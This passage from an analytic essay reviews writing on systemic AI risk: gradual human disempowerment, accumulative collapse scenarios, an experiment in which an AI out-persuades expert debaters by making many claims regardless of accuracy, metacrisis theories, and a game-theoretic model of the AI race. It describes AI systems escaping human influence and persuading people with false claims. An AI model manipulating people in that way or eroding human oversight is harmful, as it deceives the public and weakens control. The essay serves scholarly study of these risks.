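Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why a future regime might not have that weakness. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems have also always needed human labour and thought, a dependence that is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. A government that relies on income tax has reason to educate its taxpayers, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry about which orders they will refuse.

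"Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and so answer less to them. They can also buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. If AI did most of the work, and taxes on its profits paid for an automated police force and army, any state could become like this. This argument is the best available answer to the problem of permanence, and Bales cites it in support of his second route.

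The economic argument is similar. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Most goods are therefore made for people who earned the money to buy them. Without wages, people would lose their main influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have lost this influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs. In culture, they argue, even the most destructive ideologies have been limited by their need for human followers, because an ideology that ruins its followers eventually has none left. This limit would not apply to an ideology that AI systems could pass on among themselves.

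Even if people notice these harms, Kulveit and colleagues think that using one system to correct another can backfire. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a scenario of this kind into a flowchart, in which capable AI leads to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford to survive. On that analysis, much of the protection has to come late in the sequence, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues see the danger of a new dependence at this same stage.

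Although both discuss interaction, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a quite different mechanism from Bales's. In his model, visible damage leaves society less able to cope. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a country could be rich and peaceful, with little crime and excellent public services, while its people lost their say in how it is run. A minister worried about Bales's scenario would watch for riots and overloaded hospitals, while one worried about disempowerment would watch labour's share of national income and the share of tax revenue that comes from citizens.

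The two accounts can even imply opposite policies. Putting AI into the civil service may be a good way to restore a government's exhausted capacity, but it also makes the government less dependent on human officials, who can question orders.

### Slow build-up, sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a third pattern, *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken the system's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse with no recovery. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the *decisive* catastrophe she says most writers imagine, a sudden event such as a superintelligent machine pursuing the wrong goal. The accumulative pattern is close to the stress-trigger-crisis model of Lawrence and colleagues, with AI as the source of the stresses.

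She illustrates it with a thought experiment set in 2040, called MISTER after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this fictional 2040, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, old disinformation hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

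Her main addition is the trigger, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a catastrophe that needs no shock. The trigger also changes the outcome. Society collapses in MISTER, but on the routes Bales describes, it mostly becomes fixed in a state that people can't change.

She answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She says today's world is far more tightly connected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could reach the whole world, but not that survivors could never rebuild. Covid is also an odd example of irreversible harm, because economies recovered from it.

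Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing feedback loops that only make matters worse and societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Real people, he argues, interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Noah Smith made much the same criticism of polycrisis in general. Still, Jedlička thinks that conflict over AI could itself be the great disruption, and that it could start before the technology is ready, simply because people expect it.

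The charge is a little unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and redistribution, though only to argue that these may fail. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which for decades spent money to influence governments and public attitudes. But the example also supports Jedlička, since many governments eventually restricted smoking.

### Evidence for the separate harms

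In an article finished in February 2025, Bales judged that AI-written text was roughly as persuasive as text by humans, but that judgement is now out of date. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat of about 14 minutes with an AI model or a person, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

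The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words every minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters.

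The advantage thus seems to come from the number of claims made. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and a restricted one about 12, and this number predicted persuasion well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). For anyone worried about degraded knowledge, these last two findings are more troubling than the contest with the debaters.

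In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, in most cases after about ten months, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

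A single conversation does little lasting damage, but the experiments don't show what hundreds would do. Participants were also paid to take part, whereas voters would not be. The experiments therefore demonstrate a capability, but not whether it would cause harm. The same skill could inform people, and here it raised money for children. Bales himself notes that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on elections up to the time he wrote.

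The evidence on jobs is too narrow to fully support his argument. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This does not prove that AI caused the gap, and as the title indicates, there is no general loss of work. But the gap affects people at the start of their careers, among whom Turchin's theory of frustrated would-be elites would predict trouble.

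The evidence so far is weakest for harm from biological weapons. Language models beat experts on some written biology tests, but those tests don't measure whether someone can follow a protocol in a laboratory, and the few earlier hands-on studies were very small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The trial found no significant main effect. This is evidence against a large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but the trial could have missed a smaller one, and its result doesn't carry over to the stronger models released since. The finding fits Bales's view that the models of his day probably did not add much to the risk but that later ones might.

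### Measuring the interactions

Each of these studies looks at a single harm, so none of them tests INTERACTION, the part the model depends on most and the one with the least data. Bales gives reasons to expect INTERACTION but doesn't estimate its size. Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that researchers still have to model these feedbacks and check the models against historical data and experiments. *Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), which argues for designing AI around the whole planet's needs, cites systematic reviews that found a lack of methods for anticipating AI's indirect and cumulative effects.

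Testing a single link between harms looks feasible. To learn whether unemployment makes people easier to mislead, researchers could repeat the persuasion experiment with people who had just lost their jobs and similar people who had not. There is a faint hint of such a link in the existing data, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. If this difference holds up, anything that leaves the public worse informed also gives AI persuaders a slightly bigger edge. However, the difference is small, and the figures measure AI's advantage over human persuaders, not the damage done.

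Pérez-Ortiz shows with self-driving cars that knock-on effects can also be estimated on a larger scale. These cars drive more efficiently, which cuts emissions on the road by 21% on average. But they also encourage people to travel more, and building them and their infrastructure produces emissions too. Over the full life cycle, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones. In this example side effects cancelled a benefit, rather than two harms multiplying, but INTERACTION needs the same sort of accounting.

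Such work might find that some harms reduce others. Bales gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that frightens governments into careful regulation, which then prevents other harms.

### Benefits, plausibility and pace

He deliberately leaves such cases out. When he discusses cyberattacks, he sets aside the chance that AI will help defenders more than attackers. He also sets aside AI that detects disinformation or strengthens public services. He accepts that a full evaluation would have to show that the benefits won't prevent the harms, but says he doesn't have space for one.

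A list of possible failures can reasonably leave out benefits of AI that don't affect whether those failures happen. But several of the benefits that Bales omits are safeguards against them. If AI defences stop most AI attacks, the attacks never exhaust the government and the later steps in the chain don't follow. The model therefore describes what could happen if the safeguards fail, but provides little evidence about whether they will.

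Bales also sets a low standard of proof. He wants to show only that the model is plausible enough to deserve more study, and many stories about AI would pass that test. He does not claim to have shown that the risk calls for action. A government with a limited budget needs to know whether this danger is more likely, or easier to prevent, than the other dangers it could spend the money on. Bales tentatively suggests limiting the concentration of power and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate. Both would be worthwhile even if such chains of harm always stopped after one or two steps, so they are easier to defend than the model itself.

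His assumption about pace has held up least well. His judgement of AI's persuasive powers was out of date in little more than a year. METR's estimates of lengthening time horizons and of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic add to the doubt, though these estimates have problems. The assumption is under strain but has not failed, because he assumed only that people could keep engaging with events, and the alternative he had in mind was radical change within weeks or less.

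If it did fail, the slow chain from office work to dictatorship would matter less, because something more sudden would probably come first. The argument about capacity would become more important, because losing some of its ability to respond is more dangerous for a society that has less time. Bales adds that even if his assumptions hold only briefly before further changes, getting through that period well may be important.

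## Metacrisis: the search for a common cause

Bales and Kulveit start with AI and trace its harms forward, whereas writers on the metacrisis start with harms from many sources, including AI, and look for their underlying cause. They criticise polycrisis researchers for explaining how crises spread but not why societies did so little despite decades of warning. But between them they propose too many causes: innovation, liberalism, education, rivalry, fossil fuels, delusion and human evolution. Some use "metacrisis" to mean something other than a cause.

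### From the "problematique" to the metacrisis

The idea is about forty years older than the current sense of "metacrisis". The Club of Rome's *The Predicament of Mankind* (1970), a research proposal from an informal group of scientists, educators and business leaders, described a "meta-problem (or meta-system of problems)", which it called the *problematique*. The group argued that people divide reality into separate problems and solve each one in its own terms, which creates new problems elsewhere. Their example was the fall in death rates in poor countries, which they thought had increased poverty and unrest.

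The proposal contains two explanations that later writers separated. One is that problems such as poverty, malnutrition and pollution interact, which is the idea behind polycrisis. The other is that people's institutions and habits of thought suit a slower and simpler world. The Club did not say which mattered more. The last of the 49 problems in the proposal is that people do not understand the list well enough, which is also a candidate for the common cause.

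The Club also thought that only one to five years remained for useful action on nuclear escalation, and five to seven on famine. Those deadlines passed in the 1970s, and neither a nuclear war nor a worldwide famine followed.

Jones (2022) recounts that the Club chose a computer simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over another research programme. The result was *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which blamed exponential growth in population and resource use. The simulation had no variable for how people think, so the Club's best-known work left out half of the problematique.

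In *Metacrisis*, a history of the term, Jonah Wilberg traces its present sense to a 2011 paper by David Lane and Sander van der Leeuw. They argued that the financial, energy and climate crises all stem from how society organises innovation, because governments and firms treat innovation-driven growth as a primary goal. In *Complexity Perspectives in Innovation and Social Change*, his slides for a conference that March, van der Leeuw (2011) wrote that innovation threatens sustainability but a sustainable society needs it, so people must innovate differently.

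The word next appeared in a 2015 anthology that brought together two schools of philosophy. Critical realists, who follow Roy Bhaskar, hold that events come from underlying mechanisms that people can't observe directly. Integral theorists, who follow Ken Wilber, look at everything from four sides: the inner and outer aspects of individuals and of groups. In a fuel shortage, for example, the petrol station queue and the refinery are outer, while a driver's anxiety and a nation's belief that everyone should own a car are inner. The editors preferred "metacrisis" to "polycrisis" because people interpret the outer crises they live through, and those interpretations shape their response.

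The theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst came to the word independently of its other users, diagnosing a "meta-crisis of liberalism" in *The Politics of Virtue* (2016). In their account, liberals see people as individuals first and members of a society second, so the pursuit of wealth, power and pleasure replaces the pursuit of mutual respect. They argue that this leads to economic instability, social disorder and ecological damage.

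The Soviet Union is a difficult case for the claim that liberalism is the cause. It rejected liberalism, yet it drained most of the Aral Sea and built a vast nuclear arsenal. A defender could say that Soviet communism had the same modern roots as liberalism. In *Prefixing the World* (2023), the chess grandmaster and writer Jonathan Rowson quotes a later essay in which Milbank blames tensions in the foundations of the modern world. But that moves the cause from liberalism to modernity, and it is much harder to find a non-modern society for comparison.

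### Incentives or minds

Wilberg sorts these accounts into two groups, by whether the main cause is outside people or inside them. In the first group, the cause is a structure or an incentive. Daniel Schmachtenberger, whose video interviews have made the idea popular, looks for "generator functions" such as rivalry between companies. Nate Hagens, who left Wall Street to study energy, blames a one-off supply of cheap fossil fuel, which let economies grow and take on debts beyond what they can sustain once fuel becomes costlier to extract.

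Explanations in the inner family trace the metacrisis to problems of meaning, education and ways of knowing. The most developed comes from Zak Stein, a philosopher of education who also contributed to the 2015 anthology. He divides the metacrisis into four sub-crises: sense-making, capability, legitimacy and meaning.

- *Sense-making* fails if residents can't tell how fast the sea is rising.
- *Capability* fails if nobody knows how to plan and build the new town.
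- *Legitimacy* fails if residents won't accept the council's right to decide.
- *Meaning* fails if they see no reason to make sacrifices for people who will live there in sixty years.

Stein thinks all four depend on how one generation passes its culture and skills to the next, so he calls the whole an educational crisis. The four questions make a good checklist for the town, but they leave out whether it can afford to move, which may depend on a distant finance ministry. Stein's diagnosis is also hard to test. World literacy has risen greatly since 1970, when the Club of Rome included illiteracy in its list of world problems, but the other problems on the list did not go away. Stein can reply that by education he means much more than schooling, but the more he includes, the less clear it is what evidence would count against him.

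Other metacrisis theorists look for deeper causes. Stein, Wilber and Marc Gafni, writing as David J. Temple, diagnose a "global intimacy disorder", in which people treat one another and nature as instruments. According to Wilberg, Pollock and Bell's *From Polycrisis to Metacrisis* (2025) traces the entangled crises to modern beliefs about material progress, rational individualism and humanity's separateness from nature. In *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance*, he adds that some of these theorists want cultural and psychological development for its own sake, because it improves people's lives. That is a respectable aim, but personal development, such as through a meditation course, can improve someone's life without reducing the risk of war.

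Two other uses of "metacrisis" do not name a cause. Reality Studies' *Explaining Polycrisis and Metacrisis* quotes the Civilization Research Institute, which Stein and Schmachtenberger co-founded, as describing the metacrisis as a dangerous period of transition that began with nuclear weapons. Bendell, in *The Healthy Masculine in the Metacrisis*, uses the word to mean the early stage of societal collapse. Someone could accept that the world is in a dangerous period, or even starting to collapse, and still think the reasons are many and unrelated.

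### Rowson and Homer-Dixon

Rowson, who co-founded the organisation Perspectiva, makes the best-known case for preferring "meta" to "poly". He defines the metacrisis as a "historically specific threat to truth, beauty, and goodness" that comes from persistently misunderstanding and misvaluing reality. He thinks the root cause is a many-sided delusion. He illustrates this with a point from Robert Pirsig's novel *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* that people who tear down a factory but keep the way of thinking that produced it will build another.

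Rowson complains that polycrisis research treats the human being as a constant in an equation, with the researcher watching the world change and waiting for instructions. "Meta" can mean within, between or beyond, and he uses all three senses. He wants people to look at what happens within them, at the relations between them, and at whether they could get beyond thinking in terms of crisis.

He also thinks the choice of word affects what people do, as slogans like "Take Back Control" did in Britain. Andrew Curry, in *The problem with 'polycrisis'* (2023), found this persuasive and agreed that "metacrisis" leaves more room to act. Neither offers evidence that it does. Researchers could test this cheaply by describing the same crises to two similar groups, using a different word for each, and checking which group had done more about them a month later.

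Rowson gives his readers a five-question quiz. He answers yes to all five questions and says that anyone who answers no to all of them probably shares the outlook of polycrisis advocates. In *Mind over matter*, a published conversation, Thomas Homer-Dixon and Megan Shipman gave one such group's own answers, those of the Cascade Institute, which Homer-Dixon directs.

| Question, shortened | Expected answer | Actual answer |
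|---|---|---|
| Do the world's problems have an underlying cause that we might do something about? | No | No |
| Do the usual remedies of the powerful tend to make things worse? | No | Yes |
| Does this moment call for a fundamental shift in our relationship to reality? | No | Yes |
| Should we choose our terms with great care? | No | Yes |
| Does the idea of crisis itself get in the way of change? | No | Perhaps, but not necessarily |

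Homer-Dixon calls the quiz a straw man, and it plainly got his views wrong on three of the five questions. The real disagreement is over the first question. He thinks the world's problems have no single cause and that any attempt to find one is reductionist.

He does not object to giving ideas more weight, but he worries that Rowson seems to make it "ideas all the way down", as if mending human consciousness would mend everything built on it. That leaves out physical facts, above all how much modern life depends on the concentrated energy in fossil fuels. A nation that became wise overnight would still have homes heated by gas boilers. Shipman adds that a word that places the crisis inside people exaggerates their power to end it.

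Rowson's essay offers a partial reply. He says that nobody should give up their political, economic or technological tools, and he divides the world into systems, souls and society, all of which need attention. On that reading, he is only adding what polycrisis research leaves out. But he also calls delusion the root. He says it is "probably correct" that capitalism is the underlying problem, then suggests that greed and delusion drive capitalism. Homer-Dixon is therefore fair to Rowson's definition, if a little unfair to the rest of the essay. Influence may also run the other way, since cheap energy probably did much to create the consumer culture that Rowson deplores.

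### A failing capacity to adapt

A newer proposal shifts attention from what people believe to whether they can keep what they have learned. In the field guide *Polycrisis, Metacrisis, Systemic Risk*, Matt Boyd, a risk researcher in New Zealand, defines the metacrisis as "the degradation of the conditions that allow risk-reducing solutions to accumulate and persist". Suppose a country bans building on low ground after a flood. The lesson accumulates if the ban survives the next election, other regions copy it and developers can't buy exemptions. Otherwise the country will have to relearn it from another flood.

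Boyd takes the idea from evolutionary biology, where *evolvability* is the capacity to produce and keep useful adaptations. In a talk in Spain in May 2026, he and his colleague Nick Wilson listed the five conditions for it, all of which they think are eroding. Boyd's *What the Latest European Risk Analysis Conference Means for Global Risk* (2026) summarises the talk.

- *Variation*: different places try different things. The world is becoming more uniform.
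- *Modularity*: one part can fail without the others. Connections are becoming tighter.
- *Faithful transmission*: people pass lessons on accurately. Shared sources of information are fragmenting.
- *Stable selection*: rules last long enough for people to see whether they work. Governments keep reversing one another's policies.
- *Suppression of outlaws*: society restrains those who gain by harming the whole. Industries instead capture their regulators.

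This definition has an advantage over delusion or lost intimacy because researchers could measure it. They could list the safety rules that governments passed after disasters in each decade and calculate what share were still in force twenty years later. If that share were falling in many unrelated fields at once, Boyd would have good evidence.

He does not provide such a count, and some of his own material contradicts the claim by describing risk-reducing solutions that worked, some of which are spreading. He reports that the European Union is rolling out a preparedness strategy and that the Nordic countries already practise preparedness routinely. His research with Wilson found that, outside islands, countries better prepared for a pandemic had lower excess mortality from Covid.

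The field guide also describes the metacrisis as the "ultimate" drivers behind all the crises, including evolved appetites for growth and status. Boyd takes the term from the biologist Ernst Mayr. A bird migrates because shorter days change its hormones (the proximate cause), and its hormones respond this way because the response helped its ancestors survive (the ultimate cause). Boyd rightly says that these answer different questions and are not steps in a causal chain. But he then calls the ultimate drivers "upstream", which makes them sound like an earlier step. Appetites as old as the species cannot by themselves explain why a capacity would be declining now.

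It is also unclear whether the loss of capacity comes before the crises. Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and colleagues (2026) found that many of the capacities that help societies adapt can both counter a polycrisis and be weakened by it. Britain's health system during Covid, which Bales cites, fits that pattern. If such cases are typical, failing capacity is partly a result of the crises it is supposed to explain.

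The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, gives a similar diagnosis from outside this literature. He thinks cultures have too little variety and face too little selection pressure to stay adaptive on their own, and that no proven form of government could steer them deliberately. His agreement adds only limited support to Boyd's diagnosis, because both men reason from evolutionary theory and neither reports a measurement. Boyd calls the framework a theoretical lens. In July 2026 he said a preprint was imminent, but none seems to have appeared.

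### Why governments miss their climate targets

If a country promises to cut its emissions by 40% in ten years and manages 10%, an investigator who thinks in terms of polycrisis would look at what else went wrong in those years. Perhaps a gas shortage led the government to reopen coal plants, or a debt crisis made wind farms too expensive to finance. The dates would matter most, because if the shocks were the cause, policy should slip after each one and recover in between.

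A metacrisis theorist from the outer family would look at the payoffs. Suppose there are 50 such countries, and a cut by any one of them costs it 10 billion and saves each of the 50 countries 1 billion in damage. A country that acts alone pays 10 and gets back 1, so it loses 9. If all 50 act, each pays 10 and gets back 50, so each gains 40, but each would do better still by leaving the cutting to others. The theorist would call this a multipolar trap and expect failure in calm years as well as bad ones, but progress when the payoffs change, for instance because solar panels become cheap.

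Boyd describes the same trap in evolutionary language and says that no firm or state faces real selection pressure against emitting carbon. That is too strong, since power stations and factories in the European Union have needed emissions permits since 2005. His definition suggests looking instead for policies that disappeared before they could do much good, such as the carbon price that Australia introduced in 2012 and repealed in 2014.

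Testing the inner family would mean comparing beliefs. Rowson writes of "the denial of death at the root of climate inertia", a phrase that Homer-Dixon thought was close to the central issue and Shipman found meaningless. It may mean that people who cannot face their own death also avoid thinking about slow disasters. If so, an investigator could compare the climate policies of two countries with similar wealth, energy prices and exposure to warming but different attitudes to death.

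Emissions rose through the 1990s, when there was no global polycrisis. Collisions with other crises therefore can't be the whole explanation, and there must be a more permanent cause, which supports the metacrisis theorists. But economists had described the payoff problem long before anyone called it a metacrisis. The new word is useful only if the same cause also explains failures elsewhere, and the payoffs are not always the same. A country that stockpiles masks for a pandemic gets most of the benefit itself, so a multipolar trap does not explain why so many stockpiles were inadequate in 2020.

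The vocabulary can also obscure what causes what. Second Renaissance, a website that promotes these ideas, presents a layered model. Ecological collapse is a symptom at the surface, climate inaction is part of the metacrisis one layer down, and cultural beliefs lie beneath that. In this model, saying that the metacrisis causes climate inaction means only that it causes part of itself.

### Does it collapse back into polycrisis?

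Some theorists avoid choosing between inner and outer causes by including both. Nicholas Hedlund, one of the editors of the 2015 anthology, argued in his doctoral thesis that the roots of the metacrisis lie in every dimension of social life: psychological, cultural, biological and socio-ecological. The difficulty, as Wilberg points out, is that many causes of different kinds, all affecting one another, sound very much like a polycrisis.

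Hedlund answers that polycrisis researchers study only the outer crises, whereas his account also covers inner ones. Including inner crises broadens the analysis, but it does not reduce a web of causes to a common cause, and polycrisis researchers could include them too. In the stress-trigger-crisis model, a slow loss of trust in science could be a stress, just as mounting debt is. Shipman agrees that some worldviews need to change. Wilberg mentions a 2024 report to the Club of Rome on the inner side of sustainability, which takes much the same view as Hedlund without using the word "metacrisis".

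In places, Hedlund goes further and suggests that the way people know things may have a kind of primacy over the other dimensions. That would restore the distinction between metacrisis and polycrisis, since polycrisis theory gives no dimension this status. It would also expose him to Homer-Dixon's objection, because knowledge would become the foundation for everything else. Anyone who combines inner and outer causes must either give evidence that one kind comes first or accept that "polycrisis" already covers their account.

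### What would show a single cause

Researchers have sometimes found a common cause of many harms. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema. Doctors could show this by comparing smokers with people who had never smoked or had quit. Metacrisis theorists need a similar comparison, but they have only one world to study.

They could compare countries instead. Suppose researchers score many countries on how badly they handle climate change, pandemics, public debt and AI, numbered 1 to 4. If a single cause *C* accounts for everything these scores share, each score has the form

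xᵢ = aᵢC + eᵢ

where *aᵢ* measures how strongly the cause affects problem *i*, and *eᵢ* is everything peculiar to that problem. With *C* and the scores in standard units, the correlation between any two problems is the product of their *a* values. It follows that

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄

because both sides equal a₁a₂a₃a₄. If the four values are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the left side is 0.56 × 0.30 and the right side is 0.48 × 0.35, and both come to 0.168. If real scores broke this rule by more than chance allows, one cause would not be enough.

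Passing the test would prove much less, because the hidden cause might be something ordinary, such as national income. Problems that aggravate one another also rise and fall together, so they can produce a similar pattern. *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries* (2025) presents a mathematical model of such interaction, in which crises grow through their links with planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's systems stay stable. The modellers give each event a starting score from 0 to 5, which they describe as arbitrary and qualitative. The model therefore shows only that interaction could be enough to produce the pattern.

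The best existing evidence for several causes is a mapping exercise in *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, 2023), which reports 14 "Anthropocene traps", patterns of human behaviour that risk locking societies into harm. Of the possible interactions between pairs of traps, 45% were reinforcing and 3% dampening. This is the closest count so far to one that could test Noah Smith's point about shocks that offset each other, and it is evidence against his view. But the numbers rest on the participants' and researchers' judgement, and a search for traps has the same bias towards amplification as a search for polycrises. The 14 traps could also still share a common cause.

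Researchers would learn more from a change in the supposed cause than from any map. If Stein is right, a country that greatly improved how it passes on knowledge and judgement should later handle floods, epidemics and banking better, including in areas the reform did not cover. If Boyd is right, a country that stopped reversing its policies should see fewer repeated disasters of every kind. Improvement in only one field would suggest a local cause. The results would be hard to interpret, because such changes take decades and countries that make them usually change much else too.

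Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The same governments, with the same modern outlook, evolved appetites and rivalries, failed to do anything comparable about carbon dioxide. A cause present in both cases can't explain why the outcomes differed. More specific facts explain it better. Few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals and substitutes were available, whereas fossil fuels powered almost the entire economy. A metacrisis theorist can reply that a common cause makes failure more likely without making it certain, as smoking does with cancer. That is reasonable, but the theorist then has to say how much more likely, and none of these accounts includes a figure.

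## Competition as the common cause, and the race to build AI

Daniel Schmachtenberger's account of the metacrisis is easier to test than most because he describes a mechanism. He looks for *generator functions*, underlying dynamics that keep producing catastrophic risks, and finds them mainly in competition and its incentives. On Nate Hagens's podcast in 2023, he argued that competition had led to the race to build AI, and that AI would speed up everything else competition was already doing.

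### From the plough to the AI company

One of Schmachtenberger's examples is a thought experiment about the plough. To use it, farmers had to castrate a bull or buffalo, harness it and walk behind it with a whip. A people who hunt buffalo but believe in the animal's spirit refuse to treat it like this. Their neighbours, who do plough, harvest a surplus, have more children and get through bad years more easily, and they win when the two groups come into conflict. Schmachtenberger calls such a technology "obligate" because people who reject it lose to people who don't. He says that events did not happen exactly this way anywhere.

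His argument about AI has the same shape. As a list of premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A powerful technology gives an advantage to whoever adopts it.
2. Anyone who holds back therefore loses ground to rivals.
3. No binding agreement removes that cost.
4. So people abandon restraint, even if they would prefer everyone to hold back.
5. The same dynamic produces the other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear arsenals and dying oceans.
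6. AI makes every competitor better at getting what it wants, so it accelerates all of these risks.

The premise about agreements applies mostly to countries. A government can stop logging companies from felling a national forest because its police are stronger than the companies. No such power stands above governments, and each suspects the others of cheating in secret. Schmachtenberger is wary of a world authority, since one strong enough to stop everybody could become a tyranny.

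Schmachtenberger thinks the AI companies show how competitive pressure affects people with good intentions. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose founders worried that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was ahead. It became a commercial competitor backed by Microsoft (he wrongly calls it a wholly owned subsidiary). Some of its staff left over safety concerns and founded Anthropic, which took $300 million from Google and ended up in the same race. At each step, someone could reason that the most ethical people ought to build advanced AI first.

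He also thinks the market tends to promote the wrong people. Managers who see mostly opportunity release products early and earn money they can spend on lobbying. Managers who study the dangers either spend their money on safety or decide not to build a product at all, which leaves them with no revenue and little influence.

If the premises are true, dealing with the risks one by one gains very little time, because a world that avoids an AI disaster still faces engineered pandemics and the other risks. It also follows that companies or states competing with one another cannot safely build ever more general AI.

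### Alexander's rats

A *multipolar trap* is a situation in which each competitor gains by giving up something they all value, so that all end up worse off. *Metacrisis* recounts that the blogger Scott Alexander popularized the term in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) and that Schmachtenberger adopted it. Alexander takes the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for any system that everybody hates but nobody can stop.

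One of his fourteen examples is an island of rats. The first few have plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art, but they breed until food runs short. Some rats then give up art to spend longer looking for food, and they are less likely to starve than the rats who don't. After enough generations the rats are as hungry as before and there are no artists left, although none of the rats wanted art to disappear.

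Alexander also gives four reasons why life isn't already that bad. People sometimes have resources to spare, as the first rats did. There are physical limits on how hard anyone can work. Companies need customers and workers, and politicians need voters. People also make rules and enforce them. He worries that technology will weaken several of these restraints. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers well enough that they turn up, but it would no longer have to if robots picked the coffee. Kulveit and colleagues later based their account of gradual disempowerment on much the same worry.

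### A game for two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to develop AI carefully or fast. The numbers show how much each values the result.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A goes fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. Going fast is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither side is greedy or stupid.

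Now suppose a government fines any laboratory that goes fast, and the fine costs it 2. Going fast then brings 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, while being careful still brings 3 and 0, so being careful is better in both cases. Any fine above 1 would work, because a laboratory gains only 1 by speeding up. But the regulator has to catch offenders often enough that the expected fine is above 1, which for a fine of 2 means more than half the time.

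Other changes to the game matter as much as the fine. If the laboratories face this choice every month, each can threaten to go fast for ever if the other does so even once. Each then does better by staying careful, as long as next month's result matters to it at least a third as much as this month's. The threat does little to deter a laboratory if the first to succeed wins everything, which is how many people in the industry see the race.

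The trap also depends on what the laboratories believe about the danger. Schmachtenberger says that if everyone races, most likely everyone dies. If the bottom right corner of the table is changed from 1 to −10 to reflect this, a laboratory facing a fast rival does better to be careful and get 0, so speeding up is no longer the better choice in every case. The trap returns only if the laboratory believes that the danger is modest, or that a rival's recklessness will kill it anyway. Schmachtenberger partly accepts this when he says that the people who build advanced AI are mostly those who don't expect it to kill anyone. But in that case some of the problem comes from disagreement about the risk, which a fine would not resolve.

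*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. In the game above, that isn't enough, because a laboratory that considers its rival's result as well as its own must give the rival's a weight of more than a third before being careful is the better choice. The argument works better when bystanders are included. Suppose each laboratory that goes fast also does harm of more than 20 to the public. With a 5% concern for the public, the laboratory counts that harm as more than 1, which cancels the gain from speed. Mild decency can therefore be enough if people can see large harms coming, but the harms of AI are in dispute.

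### How much safety a team gives up

In reality, there are more than two developers, each with more than two options. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which any number of teams choose how much safety to sacrifice.

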